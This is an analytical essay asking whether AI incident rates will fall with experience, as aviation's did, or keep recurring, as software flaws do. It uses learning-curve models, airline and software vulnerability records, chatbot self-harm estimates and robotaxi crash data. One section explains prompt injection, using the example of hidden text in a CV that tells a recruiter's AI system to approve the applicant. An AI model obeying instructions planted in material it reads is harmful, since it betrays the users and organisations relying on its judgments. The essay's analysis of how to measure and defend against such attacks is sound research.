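# Indicators that would show whether AI safety is improving like aviation or stalling like software security

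## Two forecasts of AI safety and what each predicts

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction or deliberate misuse. Public databases, which draw mostly on news reports, now list thousands of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites two from the AI Incident Database, one of the largest: patrol robots that warded off homeless people, and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet.

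People disagree about how harm from AI will change as its use grows. Some expect AI to follow commercial aviation on a learning-curve trajectory, in which harm per unit of use falls steadily as experience accumulates and engineers correct failures. Others expect a software-like trajectory, modeled on software security, in which developers fix individual flaws but new ones of the same kinds keep appearing, so harm per unit of use shows no lasting fall. We cannot tell which forecast is right from last year's number of incidents alone.

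### Whether repairs last

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database to give AI a shared record of incidents like aviation's. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that air travel became safe because the industry committed to learning from every failure, and he tells company lawyers that their technologies are "broadly getting safer" through engineering effort. He gives no rate to support this claim, but writes that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also compares AI to aviation. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners took decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering to become safe, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting AI to follow cars and airplanes through "a process of iterative refinement".

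For this to work, somebody has to report a failure, investigators have to find its cause, engineers have to change the design, and the change has to reach every copy in use. Software makes the last step easy. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that one validated update can correct thousands of driverless cars at once, whereas a human driver who passes a stopped school bus may not learn from it. The cycle may also be faster for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the loop of development, deployment and in-service learning at about 8 months for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), compared with about 10 years for cars and 45 for airplanes, though it adds that losses do not fall by default.

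*AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system for agents that writes a new rule after each incident to block similar plans in future. In a small experiment, incidents with a code-writing agent fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. However, all three rounds drew on the same distribution of risks, so the result doesn't show what happens when the tasks change or a new model replaces the old one.

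Defenders of the software-like forecast think repair fails at this point. Their clearest example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. A job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also smuggles in commands as data. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the database from ever treating input as a command. A large language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Filtering out known attack phrases doesn't help much either, since an attacker can reword the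 attack indefinitely.

The same essay contains the best evidence against treating software history as permanent failure. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches, better defaults made them rare on websites. The main question is therefore whether engineers can find a repair that removes a whole class of failure. *Security Mindset*, an essay on two decades of software failures, describes a similar change in defending against cross-site scripting, in which attackers plant code in web pages. Cataloguing malicious inputs one by one may eventually lead someone to encode outputs instead of screening inputs. David C doubts that prompt injection will have such a remedy, and a record of individual patches wouldn't show whether he is wrong.

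OpenAI takes a position between the two. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser with a built-in agent, the company concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It still expects that repeatedly finding attacks and training against them will reduce real-world risk and make attacks more expensive. If OpenAI is right, the flaw will persist while the harm per use declines, so it matters which of the two an indicator measures.

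### Incidents and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone ever does. Security researchers catalogue software vulnerabilities under CVE, a public system of identifiers. An incident is something that happened. One vulnerability can lead to thousands of incidents or to none, and an AI system can cause an incident without an attacker or a catalogued weakness.

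The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of one, such as a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly. The database has no equally fixed definition for AI and accepts reports under a growing set of editorial rules.

Counts of flaws and counts of incidents can move in opposite directions. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reports that the share of scanned applications free of the best-known serious web flaws rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. Over a longer period, since 2008, the number of security incidents that companies reported each quarter rose 6.5-fold. Someone who compared aviation accidents with software vulnerabilities would therefore be comparing incidents with flaws, and might mistake that difference in measurement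 for a difference in how the two industries learn.

### The learning curve

The learning-curve forecast has a standard mathematical form:

r(N) = r0 · N^(-b)

Here N is cumulative exposure, the total opportunity for harm so far, measured in units such as miles driven, conversations held or hours of agent operation. The starting rate r0 is the number of incidents per unit of exposure when N equals 1, and r(N) is the rate at exposure N. The exponent b sets how quickly learning lowers the rate. If b is zero, the rate never falls, which is the simplest software-like forecast. In a more realistic version, the rate would drop after each round of fixes and climb back with the next release.

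The formula comes from reliability engineering, where J. T. Duane proposed in 1962 that, under continuous improvement, a machine's cumulative failure rate plotted against cumulative test time makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Attention's Gravitational Field* (2026), a paper on language models, briefly summarises his model. Duane's rate is a lifetime average, total failures divided by total time. If that average falls as N^(-b), the current rate falls with the same exponent and is 1 - b times the average. Engineers have since applied the power law to AI. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how many test miles a driverless car needs to reach a target failure rate.

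If b = 0.32, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling of N multiplies the rate by 2^(-0.32), or 0.80, a cut of about 20%. If cumulative and yearly exposure both grow tenfold, the rate falls to 10^(-0.32), or about 48% of what it was. Yearly incidents equal the rate times yearly exposure, so they grow by a factor of 0.48 × 10, or about 4.8, even though each use is safer. In general, when both kinds of exposure grow by a factor k, yearly incidents grow by a factor of k^(1-b), so they rise for any b below 1.

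Incident counts can rise even while AI becomes safer per use, if exposure grows fast enough. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes the common argument that rising counts are a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety. It cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase in two years. If people report incidents as readily as before, 3.7-fold growth in exposure would produce that increase with b = 0.32, and 2.4-fold growth would produce it with no learning at all. Nobody has measured overall exposure to AI well enough to choose between these explanations. The larger growth is at least plausible, since ChatGPT's weekly users alone rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures compiled in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident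 Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

Learning of this sort is slow. With b = 0.32 again, cumulative exposure must grow more than 1,300-fold to cut the rate to a tenth. If yearly use levels off, each doubling of cumulative exposure also takes longer than the one before. Defenders of the learning-curve forecast who won't name a minimum value of b have predicted rather little, because at b = 0.05 a tenfold growth in exposure lowers the rate by only 11%, which ordinary noise in the data could hide.

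### What each forecast predicts

Four measurements could distinguish between the forecasts. The exposure-adjusted incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over the same period. Recurrence is the reappearance of failures with a common cause after someone has reported that type of failure and a fix was possible. Attack difficulty is the least time, money and skill an attacker needs to make a system fail in a specified way. Tail severity is how severe the rare worst events are compared with ordinary ones.

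| Indicator | Learning-curve trajectory | Software-like trajectory | Compatible with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure-adjusted incident rate | Falls by a similar proportion with each doubling of cumulative exposure, and stays down when new models arrive | Dips after fixes and climbs back; no lasting fall | Rising yearly counts while use grows fast |
| Recurrence | Becomes rarer, including in later models and other companies' products | The same failure types return in new versions or altered forms | The exact example in a report stops working |
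| Attack cost | Rises from one generation of systems to the next | Returns to a low level whenever attackers find a new technique | Experts with enough time still find some attack |
| Tail severity | The worst events shrink relative to ordinary ones, or at least do not grow | The worst events stay as extreme, or grow as systems gain more access and authority | A new worst case on record as total use increases |

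The formula supports some of the predictions less directly than others. It describes how often incidents happen but not how severe they are, so the entry on severity also assumes that investigators give the worst failures the most attention and that their fixes work on those failures too. The entry on attack cost extends an idea about accidents to opponents, who also learn. OpenAI explicitly extends it this way when it predicts rising costs for attackers, but a critic could accept the learning curve for accidents and reject it for attacks.

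### When an observation counts as evidence

The last column of the table matters because of how evidence works. The likelihood ratio of an observation E is the number of times more probable E is under one forecast than under the other:

LR = P(E | learning-curve) / P(E | software-like)

Someone's new odds on the learning-curve forecast should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

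Suppose a reader starts at even odds and learns that yearly incidents went up while AI use grew tenfold. Both forecasts make this close to certain. If its probability is 0.95 under the learning-curve forecast and 0.99 under the other, the ratio is 0.96, and the reader's confidence in the learning-curve forecast falls from 50% to 49%. If the reader instead learns that the incident rate halved over the same growth and stayed down through two new generations of models, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.15. The ratio is then 4, and confidence rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would show the same contrast. Much news about AI safety shouldn't change anyone's confidence, because events such as a company patching a reported flaw or a researcher breaking a new model within days of release fit both forecasts.

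Healey and Jain give an example of this difficulty from cybersecurity. Google counted 97 zero-days (flaws that defenders learn of only when an attacker uses them) in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. The rise could mean that attackers are doing better, or that defenders now patch so quickly that attackers have to keep using new flaws.

Healey and Jain also come closest to proposing the four measurements as a single test, though for cybersecurity. They list what defenders would expect to see if the advantage were shifting toward them, including attackers forced into harder techniques, attackers unable to exploit the same vulnerabilities year after year, fewer incidents and fewer catastrophes. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, calls their framework the first for measuring how defenders do collectively. However, its incident measure is a fall in the total number, rather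 than a fall per unit of use.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the four indicators, exposure-adjusted rate and severity, to sort types of AI incident into phases. Its "endemic and unmitigated" phase, a persistently high rate that countermeasures have not meaningfully reduced, resembles the software-like trajectory, and its "rare and mitigated" phase is roughly where a learning curve leads. The phase definitions do not include recurrence or attack cost. No published work appears to have proposed all four indicators together as a test of AI safety.

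### Different forecasts for different domains

Both forecasts could be right about different kinds of harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes unintentional failures from the acts of adversaries, and its example from communications shows why the same fix can work against accidents, which don't adapt to it, but fail against adversaries. A checksum, a short number computed from a message and sent with it, catches accidental corruption, but an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match.

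Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split the domains in a similar way in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect commercial incentives to curb accidents in many cases, with regulation where those incentives fall short. Their example is driverless cars, where Waymo combined cautious deployment with the best safety results, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure. They are far more pessimistic about preventing misuse by changing the model itself. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has proved "extremely brittle", and they consider this limit inherent, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters, so misuse could become less harmful even while models remain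 easy to misuse.

The distinction between accidents and attacks only partly matches the distinction between the two forecasts. SQL injection attacks were deliberate, yet they declined. Social media feeds involve no attacker in the usual sense, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats them as a domain where market forces and regulators did poorly, partly because harm is much harder to trace to the product than it is after a car crash.

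Accidents are also often easier to measure than attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend for chatbot conversations about self-harm, but they could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. The earliest evidence will probably come from the domains where learning is most likely, and an average of the available data would then favour the learning-curve forecast.

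## The safety records of aviation and software on the same measures

We can test whether incident rates distinguish a learning industry from a stalled one by looking at aviation and software, whose histories we already know. Aviation's incident rates do show an industry that was learning, provided the record covers several decades. Software's record is harder to interpret because the main studies counted flaws in code rather than harm to users.

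### Five decades of air travel

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures air safety by the probability that someone who boards a commercial flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study*, an article on Barnett's 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, gives the worldwide figures:

| Period | Death risk per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1-fold |
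| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7-fold |

The risk fell 39-fold, or about 7% a year. The last row covers only five years, so it doesn't indicate a slowdown. The midpoints of the last two periods are seven and a half years apart, and at 7% a year the risk would fall 42% over that time, which matches the decline that Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports. The figures include deliberate attacks on aircraft as well as accidents, but the article gives no separate trend for attacks.

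The number of deaths also fell. Cirium, an aviation data company, puts the average number of passengers killed each year at 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

This fall in risk is much faster than the illustrative learning curve with b = 0.32 would predict. On that curve, cumulative exposure has to grow almost ninefold to halve the risk, so five halvings would take roughly 50,000-fold growth, and air travel has grown far less than that. If cumulative boardings doubled every decade, a halving of risk each decade would imply b = 1. But Barnett's figures track risk against time, so they can't show how much of the fall came from experience. He suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators.

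The lessons also spread unevenly. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record. In the first two, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the third, it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, although it had also roughly halved. Barnett points out that third-tier countries could in theory catch up faster by applying what others have already learned. A single average for all AI developers could hide a similar gap.

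### Why ten years can be too short

Yearly safety figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, look flat over the past decade. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) counts 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The average was 1.27 for the last five years and 1.31 for the last ten. IATA's measure of fatality risk averaged 0.12 per million flights over both periods. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that aviation safety has stopped improving.

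Single-year figures are even less reliable. Fatality risk rose from 0.03 in 2023 to 0.06 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025, nearly a sixfold increase in two years, but two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025 (IATA, 2026). In an earlier study, *Aviation Safety*, Barnett warned about such swings and used probabilistic models to separate real trends from chance. He noted that only eight of the more than four billion passengers who flew in 2017 died in air accidents.

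Comparing two five-year periods often wouldn't reveal the trend that made flying 39 times safer, because chance can hide a change of that size. As a rough calculation, suppose airlines have 35 fatal accidents in one period and the true rate then falls by 7% a year, so that we should expect about 24 in the next. If accidents are independent, the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of about 8, so the expected drop of 11 is only 1.4 standard deviations.

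People have misread a flat stretch before. A commentary in the trade publication FlightGlobal reported that improvement had stopped since 2003 and attributed this to countries that had not adopted proactive risk management. It may have been right about those few years, but the largest improvement in Barnett's table followed in 2008–2017.

Safety measures also depend on what is counted. Barnett (2019), in *World Airline Safety*, gives the example of a Boeing 737 that hits a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crash is equally bad news about safety whether the plane is full or two-thirds empty, but the death toll is three times as high when it is full. Counting accidents avoids this problem, but the count can be revised later. An older IATA fact sheet lists 30 accidents in 2023, while the 2026 report lists 42 for the same year, an increase of 40% that raises the rate from 0.80 to 1.16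 per million flights. Both list one fatal accident and 72 deaths. Fatal crashes are harder to miss or reclassify than lesser accidents.

### Whether learning reaches a floor

Romney Duffey and John Saull, who compared accident records across industries, argue that accident rates fall with accumulated experience towards a minimum that more experience cannot remove. Their curve has the form

r(N) = r_min + (r0 - r_min) · e^(-kN)

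N is accumulated experience, r0 is the starting rate, r_min is the floor, and k sets how quickly the rate approaches the floor. The power law introduced earlier has no floor.

An industry that has learned nearly everything it can will have a flat rate, and so will one that never learned. Only the level of the rate distinguishes them. Anyone who predicts a learning curve with a floor for AI should therefore say roughly how low the floor is, because otherwise any plateau would fit the forecast.

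Barnett doubts that aviation has reached a floor in risk. He told MIT News that the risk keeps falling, although "you might think there is some irreducible risk level." The record of the safest countries supports his view. Their risk is 1 in 80 million, far below the world average, and any floor must be at least that low. The flat decade in IATA's data could be an early sign of a floor or a temporary lull.

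### The dispute over software

The software debate started with whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla reasoned that if researchers were using up a limited supply of vulnerabilities, they should find them less often in any given release as it aged. Using ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, he followed four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant trend in any. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, which biased the result towards finding a decline, their half-life was about two and a half years. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them.

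Failing to rule out a constant rate is much weaker than showing that the rate is constant. Three of the four releases Rescorla studied had a downward slope, but each had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities, too few to tell whether the slopes were real. He acknowledged that a larger, more precise data set might reveal effects that his could not.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with more precise data on a single product, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They searched its source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Over 7.5 years and 15 versions they counted 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these flaws, which they call foundational, fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline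 was also slow. Half of the foundational flaws that were eventually found took at least 2.6 years to find.

Old flaws were common mainly because most of the code was old, not because it was unusually bad. About 61% of the lines in the last version also dated from the start. Within four years of each version's release, people had reported 21 vulnerabilities per million lines of new code in version 2.4, none in version 2.8 and 8 in version 3.0. Each figure is based on only a handful of flaws, so it's hard to say whether the programmers were improving.

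In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They measured vulnerabilities per line of code for each whole release, for code inherited from the previous release, and for new code. In both products, the density generally fell in whole releases and in inherited code. In new code it fluctuated with no lasting improvement, and programmers kept making similar mistakes, especially in managing memory. They conclude that both products became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

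Two features of this measure make the improvement look larger than it is. Recent releases seem cleaner partly because people have had less time to find their flaws. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities went unpatched for more than 477 days, and a tenth for more than seven years. Density can also fall simply because a program grows. If a browser doubles in size and its flaws increase by half, the density drops by a quarter, but an attacker has 50% more flaws to exploit.

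Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns instead, and found no sign that easily fixable flaws were running out. If they were, developers should fix fewer over time. For Mozilla, the group of products that includes Firefox, the rate of fixes did fall by 93% from its 2007 peak, but developers were moving their work to a different code repository, which could account for the fall. For the Apache web server, the rate was roughly constant from 2007. For Tomcat, another Apache product, it rose, though the data covered only 21 vulnerabilities.

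### Fixed systems and changing products

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ozment and Schechter found a decline in flaws that were in the code from the beginning, which, as Neuhaus and Plattner point out, "by definition can only become fewer". Neuhaus and Plattner counted every fix, including fixes to newly added code.

A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose that each year developers find and fix a fraction f of the flaws in a product, and that new code adds a more flaws:

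flaws next year = (1 - f) × flaws this year + a

Suppose a product starts with 100 flaws and f is 25%. If developers add no code, a is zero and about 6 flaws remain after ten years. If their new code adds 20 flaws a year, about 81 remain after the same period, and the number eventually settles at a/f, or 80. Developers fix the same share of flaws each year in both cases, and the old code improves equally, but the product that keeps changing ends the decade with only about 19% fewer flaws.

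Real products fall somewhere between these cases. OpenBSD improved as a whole because so much of each version's code came from the previous one, so repairs accumulated over years. A product that replaced most of its code with every release would lose that advantage and would improve only if its developers learned to introduce fewer flaws.

Aviation did better than this. In Barnett's figures, the risk fell over five decades even as airlines retired old aircraft and bought new designs. The comparable achievement in software would be a steady decline in the flaws that new code brings in, which neither Ozment and Schechter nor Shi and colleagues found. This is the clearest difference between the two histories, though none of the four software studies measured harm per use, for instance by dividing losses from data breaches by the amount of computing people did. Software may deserve its reputation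 as the industry that doesn't learn, but these studies don't show that it failed to reduce harm per use, as aviation did.

### Flaws and the people looking for them

Software vulnerabilities, unlike plane crashes, go unnoticed until someone looks in the right place. The number of reported vulnerabilities therefore depends not only on how many exist, but also on how many people are looking, how skilled they are and how long they spend.

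Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem. Vulnerability reports don't record how much effort went into finding the flaws, so the fall from 58 reports to 28 could mean that OpenBSD's old flaws were running out or that fewer people were hunting for them. Rescorla had the same difficulty, because his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Unknown effort also complicates comparisons between products. Shi and colleagues compared Firefox and OpenBSD at the same age and found that Firefox's vulnerability density was almost ten times OpenBSD's for most of the period, but they note that Firefox's larger user base may attract more attackers and researchers.

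The simple model shows how a count of reports can mislead. In the product that has settled at 80 flaws, developers find 20 flaws a year and add 20. If they double their effort and find half of the remaining flaws each year, discoveries jump to 40 in the first year. Anyone watching only the count would think security had worsened, although the number of remaining flaws has started to fall. Eventually 40 flaws remain instead of 80, but discoveries return to 20 a year because new code still adds 20.

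Counts of reported weaknesses in AI models have the same problem. A company that starts paying outsiders for successful attacks will probably receive more reports, even if its models haven't changed. Ozment and Schechter suggest that the estimated cost of finding a flaw may be more useful than the rate of reports, because it accounts for the searchers' effort.

### What stays fixed when AI models change

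Developers often replace AI models within months, so it isn't obvious what would correspond to OpenBSD's old code. In Ozment and Schechter's data, evidence of a decline appeared only after four years and became statistically significant after six. Most models would be replaced long before a similar test could produce a result.

Firefox 2 is a closer parallel than OpenBSD. According to Neuhaus and Plattner, later versions inherited almost none of its code, and Mozilla's rate of security fixes was highest during Firefox 2's lifetime. Repairing code that developers later discard protects the next version only if they carry the lessons over in some other way.

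Inherited flaws are also harder to trace in AI models. Shi and colleagues could follow a faulty line of code back to the release that introduced it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that are adjusted together during training, and a model trained from scratch keeps none of its predecessor's weights. It may still share its predecessor's weaknesses if developers used similar data and methods.

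Much of what surrounds a model can outlast it, including the filters on its inputs and outputs, the limits on what an agent may do, the collections of past failures used in testing, and the staff who investigate incidents. Aviation's knowledge likewise survived in training, regulation and investigation rather than in any one aircraft. Incident rates are therefore best measured for the service people use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, across every model that runs it. A rate that restarts with each model would miss the harm caused by switching models.

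Developers could still apply the distinction between inherited and new flaws by rerunning every previously reported failure on each new model and giving a team of the same size and skill the same number of hours to look for new ones. If the old failures became rarer while the team kept finding as many new ones, the pattern would match OpenBSD's history. A learning curve like aviation's would require both numbers to fall. The second test becomes harder to keep constant as the team's tools improve, because a team with better tools may find more flaws even in a safer model.

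## Incident rates per unit of exposure

The number of AI incidents that reach a database or a regulator depends on three factors:

reported incidents = reporting propensity × exposure × harm per exposure

Reporting propensity is the probability that an incident enters the data. Harm per exposure is the true incident rate, including unreported incidents. It is the only factor on which the two forecasts differ.

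Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, that 5 in every million cause harm, and that one harmful conversation in five reaches a database. There are then 500 incidents and 100 reports. A change in any one factor can double the reports:

| Change | Reporting propensity | Conversations | Harmful per million | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 million | 5 | 500 | 100 |
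| People report more readily | 40% | 100 million | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Use doubles | 20% | 200 million | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The chatbot becomes more harmful | 20% | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 200 |

A change in one factor can also hide a change in another. If reports double while use triples, and people report harm as readily as before, harm per conversation has fallen by a third. But if people have become half as likely to report harm, perhaps because chatbot failures are no longer news, it has risen by a third.

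Small changes in the reporting rate affect incident counts most when few victims report. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If another 5% of victims started to complain, complaints would roughly double without any increase in fraud.

### The monitoring question

To separate the factors, Mengesha and colleagues first define a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events to count, and over what period. For robotaxis, they ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

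They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the growth of each. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, they call the trend "mitigating". If both rise, they call it "escalating". If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls too. Where the evidence can't support a direction, they label the trend "unclassifiable".

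Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. Among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them, per calendar year? No company publishes that number, so they built an estimate for 2024 and 2025 from partial sources:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, kept the 18% or so who are in the US, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
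2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every platform and every week, that share gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI also published how often its models gave "undesired" responses in challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these figures Mengesha and colleagues estimated a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to it. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

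Harm therefore grew by a factor of 4/2.4, or about 1.67, while exposure grew by a factor of 12/4, or 3. Harm per exposure changed by a factor of

1.67 / 3 = 0.56

so it fell by 44% even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. (Mengesha and colleagues print this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the result they give, 0.55, is right apart from rounding.) A reader of the AI Incident Database might have concluded the opposite, because it had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

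### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They simulated many combinations of errors within roughly those limits. The resulting weights were 58.6% on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". Much of the unclassifiable weight comes from a rule that moves weight there when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that rule, the same inputs give about 82% on mitigating and 14% on escalating.

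The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate was itself the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. If the estimated number of users is 20% too high, both estimates are too high by the same proportion and the error cancels. Harm per exposure in 2024 is the 60% failure rate from OpenAI's figures. In 2025 it is 33%, an average of 60%, 20% and 8% weighted by monthly use, which grew over the year as the failure rate fell. If every month counted equally, the 2025 average would be 40%, and harm per exposure would have fallen by a third instead of 44%.

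The estimate therefore depends on whether OpenAI's failure rates apply to real conversations, including those on other companies' chatbots. OpenAI measured them on challenging cases, so they probably overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Other companies may have improved less. Character.AI, for example, designs its companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, to agree with users. If platforms that account for a third of all use had stayed at a 60% failure rate, harm per exposure would have fallen by 30%.

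The decline remains after each of these changes, which is some evidence of improvement. But all of it occurred in the last five months of 2025, after one new model and one update. A drop after a fix is consistent with both forecasts, so telling them apart requires data on whether the drop lasts in later models.

### Incidents and usage across frontier AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a similar comparison for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its appendix compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. The usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on access to models, with spending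 given double weight.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. In the learning-curve formula, that would imply a b of roughly 0.5, which means faster learning than the illustrative 0.32 used earlier.

The appendix also recalculates the ratio with one or two series left out, and the ratio falls in 44 of 45 combinations. So no single odd series explains the result, although the series could still share a bias. The appendix calls the exercise descriptive and lists serious weaknesses. The ratio has only three annual data points, and several series lack figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and claims not yet proved in court. Businesses also have reasons to keep AI failures quiet. The ratio doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of the worst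 losses.

Changes in reporting are the hardest of these problems to dismiss. Dividing incidents by usage removes exposure from the three-factor formula, but the result is still harm per exposure multiplied by reporting propensity. According to the appendix, growing underreporting probably outweighs growing media attention. If an incident in 2025 was half as likely to enter the data as one in 2023, the true fall in harm per use was about 60%. If it was a fifth as likely, there was almost no fall. I think a drop in reporting that large is unlikely to explain every series, but nobody has measured how much reporting changed.

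The size of the fall also depends on which series is used. Relative to business spending, entries in the AI Incident Database fell by 91.3% between 2023 and 2025. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's content-moderation figures fell by 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025. Moderation figures rise when a company looks harder for violations, so OpenAI's true improvement could be larger.

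### Deepfakes without a usable denominator

Santoro (2026) asks in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* what would count as exposure for deepfakes. It could be the number of synthetic files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which they could do harm, but no registry records any of these.

Abraham and colleagues used the stars that users give projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a proxy for exposure. They added up the stars on eight popular deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They compared this total with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using Google search data to adjust for public interest. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, at 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run average, with an almost flat trend.

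Abraham and colleagues label this period "endemic and unmitigated", the phase closest to the software-like trajectory. Under their full set of rules, it would be "endemic and mitigated", but they chose the harsher label because nobody has shown that an outside intervention reduced deepfake risk at a structural level. They also caution that the series measures reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than risk per use.

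Stars are a poor measure of how much people use a tool. A programmer can star a tool and never run it, and a fraudster can make thousands of fakes without starring anything. If the number of deepfakes has grown faster than the number of stars since 2022, harm per deepfake may have fallen even though the series stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues found the same pattern with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but those versions also rely on stars.

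### Robotaxis and the human benchmark

Robotaxis have a far better denominator, because companies can count miles. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo counts its crashes using reports that a federal regulator requires. It adjusts both human rates for where its cars drive, and it also adjusts the 3.77 figure for crashes that people never report to the police.

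The newest peer-reviewed study in this series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage insurance claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower.

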